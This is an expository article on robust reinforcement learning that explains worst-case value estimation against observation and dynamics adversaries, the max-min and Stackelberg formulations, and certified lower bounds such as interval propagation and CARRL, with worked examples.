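# Conservative and optimistic value estimation in robust reinforcement learning

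## Values, adversaries and the two directions of error

Robust reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents to keep performing well when something disturbs them. An agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment (a video game, a simulated robot, a road) and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. Ordinary training seeks the behaviour that earns the most reward under undisturbed conditions. Robust training adds an adversary, which may be a real attacker or a stand-in for sensor noise and worn machinery, and seeks behaviour that still earns a high reward when the adversary does as much damage as fixed limits allow.

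The quantity of interest is then a worst case. Researchers can rarely compute it exactly for a neural network agent, so training methods estimate it. Some estimates are too low and others too high, and the two errors lead to different failures.

### Values without an adversary

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of states $s$, actions $a$, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

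The value function $V$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The action value $Q$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed as well, whether or not the policy would have chosen it:

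$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of the discount factor with an agent in the middle of a five-cell corridor, where entering the cell at one end gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 1$, moving in either direction is worth 1 because the agent can still reach the goal after a detour, so it can't use the values to choose a direction. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving toward the goal is worth 0.9 and moving away first is worth about 0.73. With $\gamma = 0$, both are worth 0 because the goal is more than one step away.

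Nobody has to add up infinitely many rewards to find these numbers. The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state follows, and this relation, the Bellman equation, also serves as an update rule:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The Bellman operator applies this update to all states at once. The Bellman error is the difference between a value function and its update, and it is zero everywhere only for the true $V^\pi$. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an initial error of 10 falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds. If the update takes the best action instead of averaging over $\pi$, the same procedure leads to the values of the best possible policy.

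The update needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually lacks. Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, makes do with experience. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent moves its estimate a small step $\eta$ towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

It then acts, most of the time, by picking the action with the highest $Q$. That is awkward when actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint. Actor-critic methods therefore keep a separate policy $\pi_\theta$ (the actor) beside the value estimate $Q_w$ (the critic). The critic learns from Bellman targets, and the actor's parameters $\theta$ move in whatever direction raises the critic's score:

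$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q_w(s,a)$$

Errors in the critic therefore become errors in the actor's behaviour. If the critic estimates worst-case value, the actor will favour the actions with the highest estimates, even when those estimates are wrong.

### What changes when a network replaces the table

In the simplest setting, the agent keeps a table with one value for each pair of state and action. Q-learning with this table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. But a table with an entry for every possible camera image or video-game screen would be impossibly large. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters, today usually a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt,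 Guez and Silver, 2016) examines a deep Q-network, or DQN, with about 1.5 million parameters that takes the last four frames of an Atari game as input and returns a value for every action.

Updating a table changes one entry, but updating a network changes parameters that all states share, so correcting the value of one state can make the values of others worse. The target also moves, because it includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value. Murphy notes that Q-learning may diverge under these conditions, and Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists assuming that tabular convergence transfers to neural networks as one of the field's practical pitfalls.

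Some of the resulting errors are biased in one direction, even without an adversary. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 10 and the network estimates them at 9 and 11. The estimates are right on average, but the Q-learning target uses the maximum, 11, which is too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that inaccuracy from any source can cause this upward bias, and that DQN overestimated values in several Atari games, sometimes vastly.

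Networks also make the worst case harder to find. If an adversary can choose among five false observations, one can check the agent's response to each. If it can choose any point in a small region around the true observation, there are infinitely many candidates, and the network may respond to them irregularly. One can search the region for a damaging point, though the search may miss the worst one. Another option is to calculate limits on the network's response that hold for the whole region, but these may be looser than necessary.

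### Altered observations and altered dynamics

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five things an attacker can target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. Attacks on observations and attacks on the environment's dynamics lead to different definitions of the worst case.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the framework that much later work on observations uses. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$. The agent chooses its action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, but the environment transitions from the true $s$. For example, an error in a car's satellite position does not move the car, but the route it plans from the wrong position runs into a wall. The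 adversary must choose $\nu(s)$ from a perturbation set $B(s)$, usually all observations within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one, because the problem can become trivial without this restriction.

When the dynamics are altered, the agent still sees the true state, but the transition probabilities may be any member of a set $\mathcal{P}$. A robust Markov decision process models this case and evaluates each policy under the worst member of $\mathcal{P}$. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) mentions mass and friction coefficients as typical uncertain quantities. For example, a robot may be heavier, or the floor more slippery, than in the simulation used for training.

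An adversary that alters observations can harm the agent only through the agent's reactions to them, so a policy that ignores its input is immune. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the policy that is best without an adversary gets no reward once the adversary misreports the states, while a policy that acts at random gets the same reward as before. An adversary that changes the environment itself, for example by making the floor slippery, can harm even a policy that ignores its input.

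### The max-min objective

Robust training asks for the policy whose worst case is best. For altered observations, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, write this as

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$$

where $\pi\circ\nu$ stands for the policy $\pi$ acting on observations that $\nu$ has altered. For altered dynamics the objective has the same shape, and *Robust Successor Features* (2026) spells it out as an expected discounted reward:

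$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

In both formulas, the inner minimum over adversaries gives a policy's worst-case value, and the outer maximum selects the policy for which that value is highest. The adversary chooses after the policy is fixed, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its policy. If the adversary can only report the truth, the minimum has no effect and the problem reduces to ordinary training. A policy's value in that case is its nominal value. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) argues that robust training should keep the gap between a policy's nominal and worst-case performance small.

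The minimum is much harder to compute than to write down. For altered dynamics, the problem is NP-hard when the set $\mathcal{P}$ can have any form, as *ADARL* (2025) notes, so no efficient general method is known. To avoid this difficulty, *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the common assumption that the adversary's options for one state and action do not depend on its choices elsewhere. For altered observations and a fixed policy, a worst-case version of the Bellman equation defines the value exactly, but solving it requires finding the worst observation in every state. Training an adversary by reinforcement learning is an alternative, but it takes extra experience from the environment, and *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) points out that the adversary's learning problem may be harder than the agent's.

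### Too low and too high

A hypothetical policy has a nominal value of 10. The most damaging adversary that the perturbation set allows would reduce it to 6, but nobody knows this. A proof gives a certified lower bound of 4, meaning that no allowed adversary can push the value below that, and the strongest known attack reduces it to 8.

A conservative estimate is below the quantity being estimated, and an optimistic one is above it. Here that quantity is the worst-case value, 6, so an estimate of 4 is conservative and an estimate of 8 is optimistic. Using the nominal value of 10 as an estimate of the worst case would be even more optimistic.

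The certified bound comes out low because it is a minimum over too many actions. Convex relaxation methods compute lower and upper bounds on a network's output that hold for every observation in the perturbation set. Liang and colleagues use these bounds to find the actions an adversary could mislead the agent into taking. Because the bounds are loose, they admit some actions that no allowed observation would cause. Including these extra actions can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the result is a lower bound on the worst-case value.

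An attack errs in the other direction for an equally simple reason. The worst-case value is a minimum over all allowed adversaries, and any particular attacker is just one of them. A better attacker might exist, but none can bring the value below the minimum. (Measured returns carry sampling noise on top of this, since they are averages over a limited number of runs.)

What each error costs shows up when someone has to choose between policies. Call the policy above A and put two other invented ones beside it:

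| Policy | Nominal value | Best attack found | True worst case | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Policy A has the best worst case. Selecting by certified limit picks B instead, only because B's limit is tight, even though B earns less than A both with and without an adversary. This is needless caution, because the agent gives up reward to avoid damage that no allowed adversary could inflict. Selecting by the best attack found picks C, because the attack missed C's weakness. This is false assurance, which becomes apparent only when a stronger adversary appears.

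Errors in the certified limits cause harm when they differ between policies, or between states and actions within one policy. A constant error, such as every limit being exactly 2 too low, would leave the ranking of the three policies correct.

Testing only against weak disturbances can make an agent seem more robust than it is. Li and colleagues trained an agent in the ordinary way to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and then disturbed its observations by up to 0.075. The agent scored 3081 on average when undisturbed and 2923 under random noise, a loss of about 5 per cent. A tester who tried only random noise would have called it robust. Four other attacks reduced its score to between 756 and 2035, and an adversary trained by reinforcement learning reduced it to 79. The true worst case may be lower still, since 79 is only the lowest score measured in the experiment.

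The two estimates also support different claims. A certified lower bound of 4 guarantees that the policy will earn at least 4, and if the task requires no more than that, it hardly matters that the true worst-case value is 6. An attack that reduces the policy's return to 8 doesn't guarantee any minimum, but it disproves the claim that the policy will always earn at least 9.

### Other uses of the two words

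"Conservative" and "optimistic" both have other meanings in the same literature. "Optimism in the face of uncertainty" is a deliberate exploration rule that gives a bonus to actions whose value is still uncertain. Van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing this rule with the overestimation caused by the maximum in Q-learning. That overestimation appears after updating and can hinder learning.

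The term "conservative" is just as ambiguous. Conservative Q-Learning, a method for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, lowers the values of actions the policy proposes relative to those of actions in the data. It guards against missing data, whether or not there is an adversary. *RankQ* (2026) criticises it for placing no limit on how far the values can fall. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) criticises attacks of fixed strength as either overly destructive or "too conservative". In this sense, a conservative attack is a weak one, which yields an optimistic estimate of the worst case.

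A method can also be cautious about the adversary and still overestimate nominal values. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, compared ordinary agents on Atari games with agents whose training penalised changes in the preferred action under small disturbances of the input. The robustly trained agents assigned higher values to their preferred actions, although they earned about the same reward. The penalty depends on how actions compare with one another near a given state, so it can be small even when all the values are far too high. In the example above, such an agent could be safe against every allowed adversary and still estimate its policy's nominal value at 13 when the policy earns 10.

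## The exact worst-case objective

The comparison of policies A, B and C assumed that their true worst-case values were known. One can compute such values exactly when all states and actions fit in a table. Finding the policy that maximises them is much harder, and in some problems no single policy does best from every starting state.

### The adversary's own decision problem

In the state-adversarial Markov decision process of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary picks a report $\hat s$ from the perturbation set $B(s)$ of the true state $s$, and the agent draws its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$. Andam and colleagues still used this framework in 2026.

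The value of a state under attack differs from the value of the state the adversary reports, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. For example, if the adversary tells a car on an empty road that it is about to hit a wall, the reported state has a terrible value, but the car only brakes. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack that searches for the reported state with the lowest value was usually weak against agents trained with PPO, a common actor-critic method.

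Now hold the agent's policy fixed and take the adversary's side. The agent becomes part of the environment, and the adversary's reports play the role of actions:

$$\hat P(s'|s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,P(s'|s,a), \qquad \hat R(s,\hat s) = -\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,R(s,a)$$

This is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. Zhang and colleagues attach a large penalty to every report outside $B(s)$. If the agent's rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted return is at most $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The adversary therefore loses at most 100 if it makes only allowed reports, so any penalty above 100 is enough to make a forbidden report the worse choice.

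Standard results for finite decision processes now apply to the adversary. They guarantee that a single adversary does the most damage in every state, and that it needs neither memory nor randomness. Liu and colleagues similarly prove that when an agent must also keep a separate cost, such as collisions, below a limit, no randomised attacker can raise that cost more than the best deterministic one.

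A policy can be fragile even without neural networks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a table to solve a small grid world in which an agent must reach a target and avoid traps. The agent reached the target easily when nothing disturbed it. They then solved the decision problem of an adversary that could shift the agent's reported position by one cell, and this adversary repeatedly led the agent into a trap.

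### The worst-case Bellman operator

The ordinary Bellman operator averages over the actions that the policy might take. The worst-case version takes the report that makes this average smallest:

$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The report $\hat s$ appears only inside the policy, while the reward and the transition depend on the true state.

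If the policy is deterministic, each report leads to one action, so choosing a report amounts to choosing from the set of actions that allowed reports can induce. Liang and colleagues call this set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s)$ and write the operator for action values:

$$(\underline{\mathcal{T}}Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning has a maximum over all actions in the same place, because there the agent makes the choice.

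Zhang and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{L}$ is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two value functions shrinks the largest difference between them by a factor of at least $\gamma$. Take two value functions $V_1$ and $V_2$ that differ by at most $D$ in any state. For one state $s$, let $f_1(\hat s)$ and $f_2(\hat s)$ be the sums inside the minimum when the adversary reports $\hat s$. Subtracting one from the other cancels the immediate rewards:

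$$f_1(\hat s) - f_2(\hat s) = \gamma \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[V_1(s') - V_2(s')\big]$$

The right-hand side is $\gamma$ times a weighted average of differences, none of which exceeds $D$. So for any single report, $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ by at most $\gamma D$.

The adversary may prefer different reports under the two functions, so the minima need a separate step. Let $\hat s_2$ be the report that minimises $f_2$. Then

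$$\min f_1 \;\le\; f_1(\hat s_2) \;\le\; f_2(\hat s_2) + \gamma D \;=\; \min f_2 + \gamma D$$

Swapping the two functions gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the minima also differ by at most $\gamma D$. This holds in every state:

$$\|\mathcal{L}V_1 - \mathcal{L}V_2\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|V_1 - V_2\|_\infty$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute difference over all states. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one value function $V^*$ satisfies $\mathcal{L}V^* = V^*$, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point.

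It remains to show that $V^*$ is the worst-case value. For any adversary $\nu$, we can update $V^*$ with the ordinary Bellman operator for the policy under attack by $\nu$. This update can raise values but never lower them, because $V^*$ is already computed with the most harmful report in every state. The same is true of each further update, and the updates converge to $V^{\pi\circ\nu}$, so $V^* \le V^{\pi\circ\nu}$. The two are equal for the adversary that always sends the minimising report, so $V^*$ is the lowest value any adversary can cause.

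The proof also gives an algorithm. Zhang and colleagues set every state's value to zero, then go through the states, try every allowed report in each, and store the lowest result. They stop when a full pass changes no value by more than a chosen threshold. If no reward is negative, the values increase towards the exact answer, so stopping early gives a conservative estimate. Starting every state at the highest possible return would give an optimistic one.

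### No policy is best in every state

With a way to evaluate any policy exactly, one might expect to find the best policy by comparing them. Zhang and colleagues show that this can fail, using the three-state example from the previous section. The states form a circle, $S_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to S_1$. The agent can stay where it is or move to the next state. Moving pays 1 in $S_1$, staying pays 1 in $S_2$ and $S_3$, and everything else pays nothing. The adversary may report any state as any other, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The first four rows below are their worst-case values, and the last row comes from solving the same equations for one more policy:

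| Policy | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in $S_1$, stay in $S_2$ and $S_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Without an adversary, the policy in the first row is best, earning 100 from every state. With one, it earns nothing. The adversary reports $S_2$ when the true state is $S_1$, so the agent stays and gets no reward, and reports $S_1$ in the other two states, so the agent moves and gets no reward. The other four policies ignore the reports, so their worst-case values equal their nominal values.

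Randomizing actions helps here, which it never does in an ordinary Markov decision process. Of the eight deterministic policies, six depend on the reports, and the adversary can reduce the value of each to zero in every state. The other two, always staying and always moving, earn less from $S_1$ than choosing between the two actions by coin flip.

A policy that is best in every state would have to earn 100 from $S_2$, which it can do by always staying, and at least 60.7 from $S_1$. To earn 100 from $S_2$, the agent must stay at every step whatever state the adversary reports, including $S_1$. But an agent that always stays never leaves $S_1$ if it starts there, and earns nothing. So no stationary policy (one that follows the same rule at every step and has no memory) is best in every state. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that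 the same can happen when several agents act together.

The difficulty comes from hiding the true state, since an agent that always sees its state can use a different rule in each one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies a model in which the adversary instead changes the transition probabilities after seeing the agent's action. In that model, one policy is best from every starting point, and it needs only the current state and a count of the adversary's past deviations.

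### Hidden states and memory

An agent that receives "$S_1$" from an adversary is like one with a faulty sensor. The usual model for a faulty sensor is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which each true state produces observations with known, fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that the agent faces a POMDP if the adversary's rule never changes. The best policy in a POMDP generally depends on past observations and actions, because a series of unreliable readings gives more information about the true state than a single one.

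In their grid world, a standard POMDP solver found a controller with eight memory states that almost cancelled the attack. But that controller was computed for one particular adversary. A real attacker could study it and choose different reports, so the observation probabilities depend on the agent's policy, which a fixed-sensor model can't capture. POMDPs are also hard to solve. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, note that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard over a finite number of steps and undecidable in the worst case.

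Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory could restore a policy that is best in every state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, proved that it can't, using the same three states. Suppose an agent with memory earns 100 from $S_3$ and more than zero from $S_1$. If it starts in $S_1$ and the adversary reports the state truthfully, it must have a positive probability of moving after some number of "$S_1$" reports, having stayed until then. If it starts in $S_3$ and the adversary reports "$S_1$" the same number of times, the agent can't tell the two situations apart, so it may move at the same point. Moving in $S_3$ forfeits a reward, so the agent's worst-case value from $S_3$ is below 100, which contradicts the assumption.

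A best policy does exist for a given starting point, or for given probabilities of starting in each state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove this for agents that may randomise and remember everything. They also convert the problem into a type of game for which a solver was available. The solver keeps lower and upper bounds on the game's value and narrows the gap between them, so it produces both a conservative and an optimistic estimate.

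They tested it on 12 decisions of the Atari game Freeway, with two possible starting screens similar enough for the adversary to make the agent confuse them. The agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.759 when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did. With the game's usual fixed start, the adversary could not lower the agent's value, because the agent could play a memorised sequence without looking at the screen. Giving both sides memory doesn't always help the agent. In a two-step game built to show this, it cut the agent's value from 0.25 to 0, because the adversary could adapt its reports to the agent's earlier action.

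Exact solving of this kind is limited to small problems. Every two additional decisions multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30, and a randomly generated game with ten decisions and four actions took about 37 minutes to solve. The 12 decisions in Freeway cover only 360 frames of play.

Evaluating a fixed policy remains easier than finding the best one even when the policy has memory, but the computation time depends on what the adversary is allowed to do. Kraske and colleagues ask how far a sensor's error probabilities can drift before a policy's value falls below a required level. If the probabilities can change from step to step, their method takes polynomial time. If they are unknown but constant, it can take exponential time, because probabilities chosen to hurt the agent in one situation must also apply in all the others. The worst case with changing probabilities is a conservative estimate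 of the worst case with constant ones, because the adversary has more options.

### Who commits first

The objective $\max_\pi \min_\nu$ has the agent commit to a policy and the adversary respond. If the adversary had to commit first, the agent could tailor its policy to a known attack, and the objective would be $\min_\nu \max_\pi$. For any starting point, the agent can never do worse under the second order:

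$$\max_\pi \min_\nu V^{\pi\circ\nu} \;\le\; \min_\nu \max_\pi V^{\pi\circ\nu}$$

This is because, for any policy $\pi_0$ and any adversary $\nu_0$, the worst-case return of $\pi_0$ is at most its return against $\nu_0$, which is at most the return of the best response to $\nu_0$. Since this holds for every pair, it holds for the policy with the highest worst-case return and the adversary whose best response has the lowest return.

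The game of matching pennies shows how large the gap can be. Each player shows one side of a coin. The agent wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ:

| | Adversary shows heads | Adversary shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows heads | 1 | −1 |
| Agent shows tails | −1 | 1 |

If both must choose a definite side, an agent that commits first always loses, because the adversary shows the opposite side, so max-min is −1. An agent that moves second always wins, so min-max is +1. If the agent instead shows heads with probability $p$ and the adversary shows heads with probability $q$, the agent's expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. The agent can guarantee 0 by choosing $p = 1/2$, and the adversary can hold it to 0 by choosing $q = 1/2$, so max-min and min-max are both 0.

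Max-min equals min-max in every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided the players can choose among their plans at random. This is von Neumann's minimax theorem, and it relies on the fact that a player who picks one of two plans at random earns the average of what the plans earn. Kaplowitz and colleagues use the theorem to show that the same equality holds in the state-adversarial problem for a given start. They treat every complete plan over $N$ steps as one option in a finite game, then let $N$ grow. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after step 1,000 adds less than 0.005 to the return, so cutting the game off that late barely changes it.

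When policies are restricted, mixing two of them may no longer average their values. In the three-state example, an agent could toss a coin once at the start and then either always stay or always move. Its average return would be 16.8 from $S_1$ and 66.5 from $S_2$. An agent with a memoryless policy can't remember the toss, so it has to toss again at every step, and its average return is 50 from both states. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies can give a value higher or lower than the average of their values, so von Neumann's theorem no longer applies.

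Neural networks depart further from its conditions. Averaging the weights of two networks need not average even their action probabilities. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that the two orders generally differ in deep reinforcement learning because the return, as a function of the network parameters, is neither concave for the agent nor convex for the adversary. A network that always takes its highest-rated action also can't randomize, like the pennies player who can't mix.

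An attacker usually acts after the agent's policy is set, so max-min is the relevant value. If training an agent against one fixed adversary succeeds, the return is at or above min-max, so it is an optimistic estimate of the worst-case value the agent can guarantee.

### The agent as leader

Many earlier methods for training an agent alongside an adversary aimed for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Matching pennies has no such pair if the players can't randomize, because the loser always gains by switching. The agent's problem as first mover still has a solution, though a poor one, since either side of the coin guarantees only −1. A game in which a leader commits and a follower responds is a Stackelberg game. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) studies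 image classifiers rather than agents, and proves that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists for networks of a fixed size and shape, whereas a Nash equilibrium may not exist.

Huang and colleagues formulate robust reinforcement learning in this way, for adversaries that alter the dynamics, for example by pushing on a robot's joints. The agent has parameters $\theta$, the adversary has parameters $\psi$, and $f(\theta,\psi)$ is the agent's expected return:

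$$\max_\theta f(\theta,\psi^*(\theta)), \qquad \psi^*(\theta) \in \arg\max_\psi \big[-\alpha f(\theta,\psi) + (1-\alpha)\,U(\psi)\big]$$

Here $U(\psi)$ is the highest return that any agent could achieve in the environment the adversary creates, approximated by training a second agent. With $\alpha = 1$ this term disappears and the formula is the max-min objective. The term is included because a purely hostile adversary may create an environment that no agent can solve, from which the agent learns nothing.

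Suppose the adversary can create two environments. In the first, the agent's return is 2, the highest possible. In the second, its return is 4, but it could reach 10. With $\alpha = 1$, the adversary picks the first environment because the agent's return is lowest there. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it maximises the agent's regret, the gap between the possible and the actual return, and picks the second. The agent can improve in that environment, but its return of 4 is not its worst case. With $\alpha = 0$, the adversary creates the environment with the highest possible return, regardless of how the agent performs.

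A leader should also anticipate the response when it learns. Ordinary gradient methods treat the adversary as fixed during each update, and in matching pennies with mixing this makes the two probabilities circle around 1/2 instead of settling there. Huang and colleagues use the total derivative:

$$\frac{df}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \psi}$$

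The second term measures how the adversary's best response shifts when the agent changes. In the pure max-min game, this term is zero at a smooth best response because a small change in $\psi$ can't lower $f$. The term matters before the adversary reaches its best response, and when $\alpha$ is below 1.

If the adversary always has exactly one best response, the leader earns at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium, since it could commit to its Nash strategy and get the Nash response. For neural networks, the method is only guaranteed to converge to a local equilibrium, one that small changes can't improve, and only under suitable smoothness conditions. The second derivatives it needs also take a lot of computation for large networks.

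## Estimates from below: certified limits and worst-attack critics

Certified methods calculate a lower bound on a network's output over the whole perturbation set, so they don't need to search for the most damaging report. The bound is useful only if it isn't far below the true minimum.

### Interval bounds, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to calculate such a limit. It starts with a range for every input, such as a reported position plus or minus 0.1 metres. From these it works out a range for every unit in the first layer, then in the second, and so on to the output. In a linear layer $z = Wh + b$, the lower limit of unit $i$ combines the lowest inputs where the weight is positive with the highest inputs where it is negative:

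$$\underline z_i = b_i + \sum_j \big[\max(W_{ij},0)\,\underline h_j + \min(W_{ij},0)\,\overline h_j\big]$$

Swapping $\underline h_j$ and $\overline h_j$ gives the upper limit. Next comes an activation function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Since the ReLU never decreases, applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

Every step is safe, but the result can be loose. The function $Q(x) = -|x|$ is a network with two ReLU units:

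$$Q(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

For $x$ between −1 and 1, the ranges are:

| Quantity | True range | Interval range |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $Q(x)$ | −1 to 0 | −2 to 0 |

The output could reach −2 only if both units were at 1 together, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once. The method computes a separate range for each unit and does not account for both units depending on the same $x$. Splitting the input range at zero fixes the error in this example, because one unit is then off in each half. But halving the range of each of 100 inputs would produce $2^{100}$ pieces.

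Other convex relaxations keep track of the shared input. Fast-Lin, the method that Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapt for agents, encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. If the unit's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

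In the example, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(-x+1)/2$. They sum to 1 for every $x$, so the lower limit on $Q$ is −1, the true minimum. But for the even simpler network $Q(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the lower line falls to −0.5 at $x = -1$, while plain intervals give the correct limit of 0, since a ReLU can't output a negative number. Everett and colleagues attribute much of the looseness of their limits to this lower line, which sinks further as the perturbation set grows. Calculating the exact output range of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every fast method leaves some looseness.

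### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed minimum

Everett and colleagues use these limits in CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL), a defence for a DQN that has already finished ordinary training. The agent receives a report $\hat s$ and knows that the true state lies within $\epsilon$ of it. For each action it calculates a lower limit $Q_l$ on the network's output over all those possible states, and it takes the action whose limit is highest:

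$$a = \arg\max_a Q_l(\hat s,a), \qquad Q_l(\hat s,a) \le \min_{s\in B(\hat s)} Q(s,a)$$

For example, driving straight might have an estimated value of 9 at the reported state but a lower limit of 2, while swerving has an estimated value of 7 and a lower limit of 6. An ordinary DQN would then drive straight, and CARRL would swerve. The same calculation gives upper limits. If none exceeds 10, swerving is at most 4 worse than the best action for the unknown true state, according to the network's values.

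Looseness in the certified limits rarely changed the agent's choice when perturbations were small. Everett and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with a slower, tighter relaxation in a simulated collision-avoidance task. For perturbations below 0.1, the two methods chose the same action in more than 99 per cent of steps, but they agreed less often when perturbations were larger. In one state, the lowest value found by dense sampling was 0.30, while the certified limit was 0.16.

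On cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, an ordinary DQN scored 200 with accurate observations. An attack of size 0.075 cut this to 105. CARRL, set to allow for errors of up to 0.1, scored 200 under the same attack, but its score fell steeply when it was set to allow for much larger errors. In the collision-avoidance task, an agent that allowed for an error of 2 metres in the other agent's position ran away and never reached its goal, even though its observations were accurate. Everett and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the cautious actions took the agent into situations unlike those in its training, where the network's values are unreliable.

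Such caution can also arise when the bound is exact, as it did in their test on the Atari game Pong. The adversary moved the image of the ball down by up to 7 pixels, and the agent checked every possible ball position, so its minimum over positions was exact. The score still peaked when the shift the agent allowed for was about equal to the real one. Beyond that point, the agent was guarding against shifts the adversary could not produce, and its score fell.

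### One step is not the whole return

CARRL's limit applies to a network's output, which can differ in two ways from the reward an attacked agent will collect. One is that the network may be wrong. Everett and colleagues assume that training has converged to the optimal values $Q^*$, and note that if the network's error is at most $\alpha$, subtracting $\alpha$ from every limit restores the guarantee. This doesn't change the agent's choice, because the same amount is subtracted for every action.

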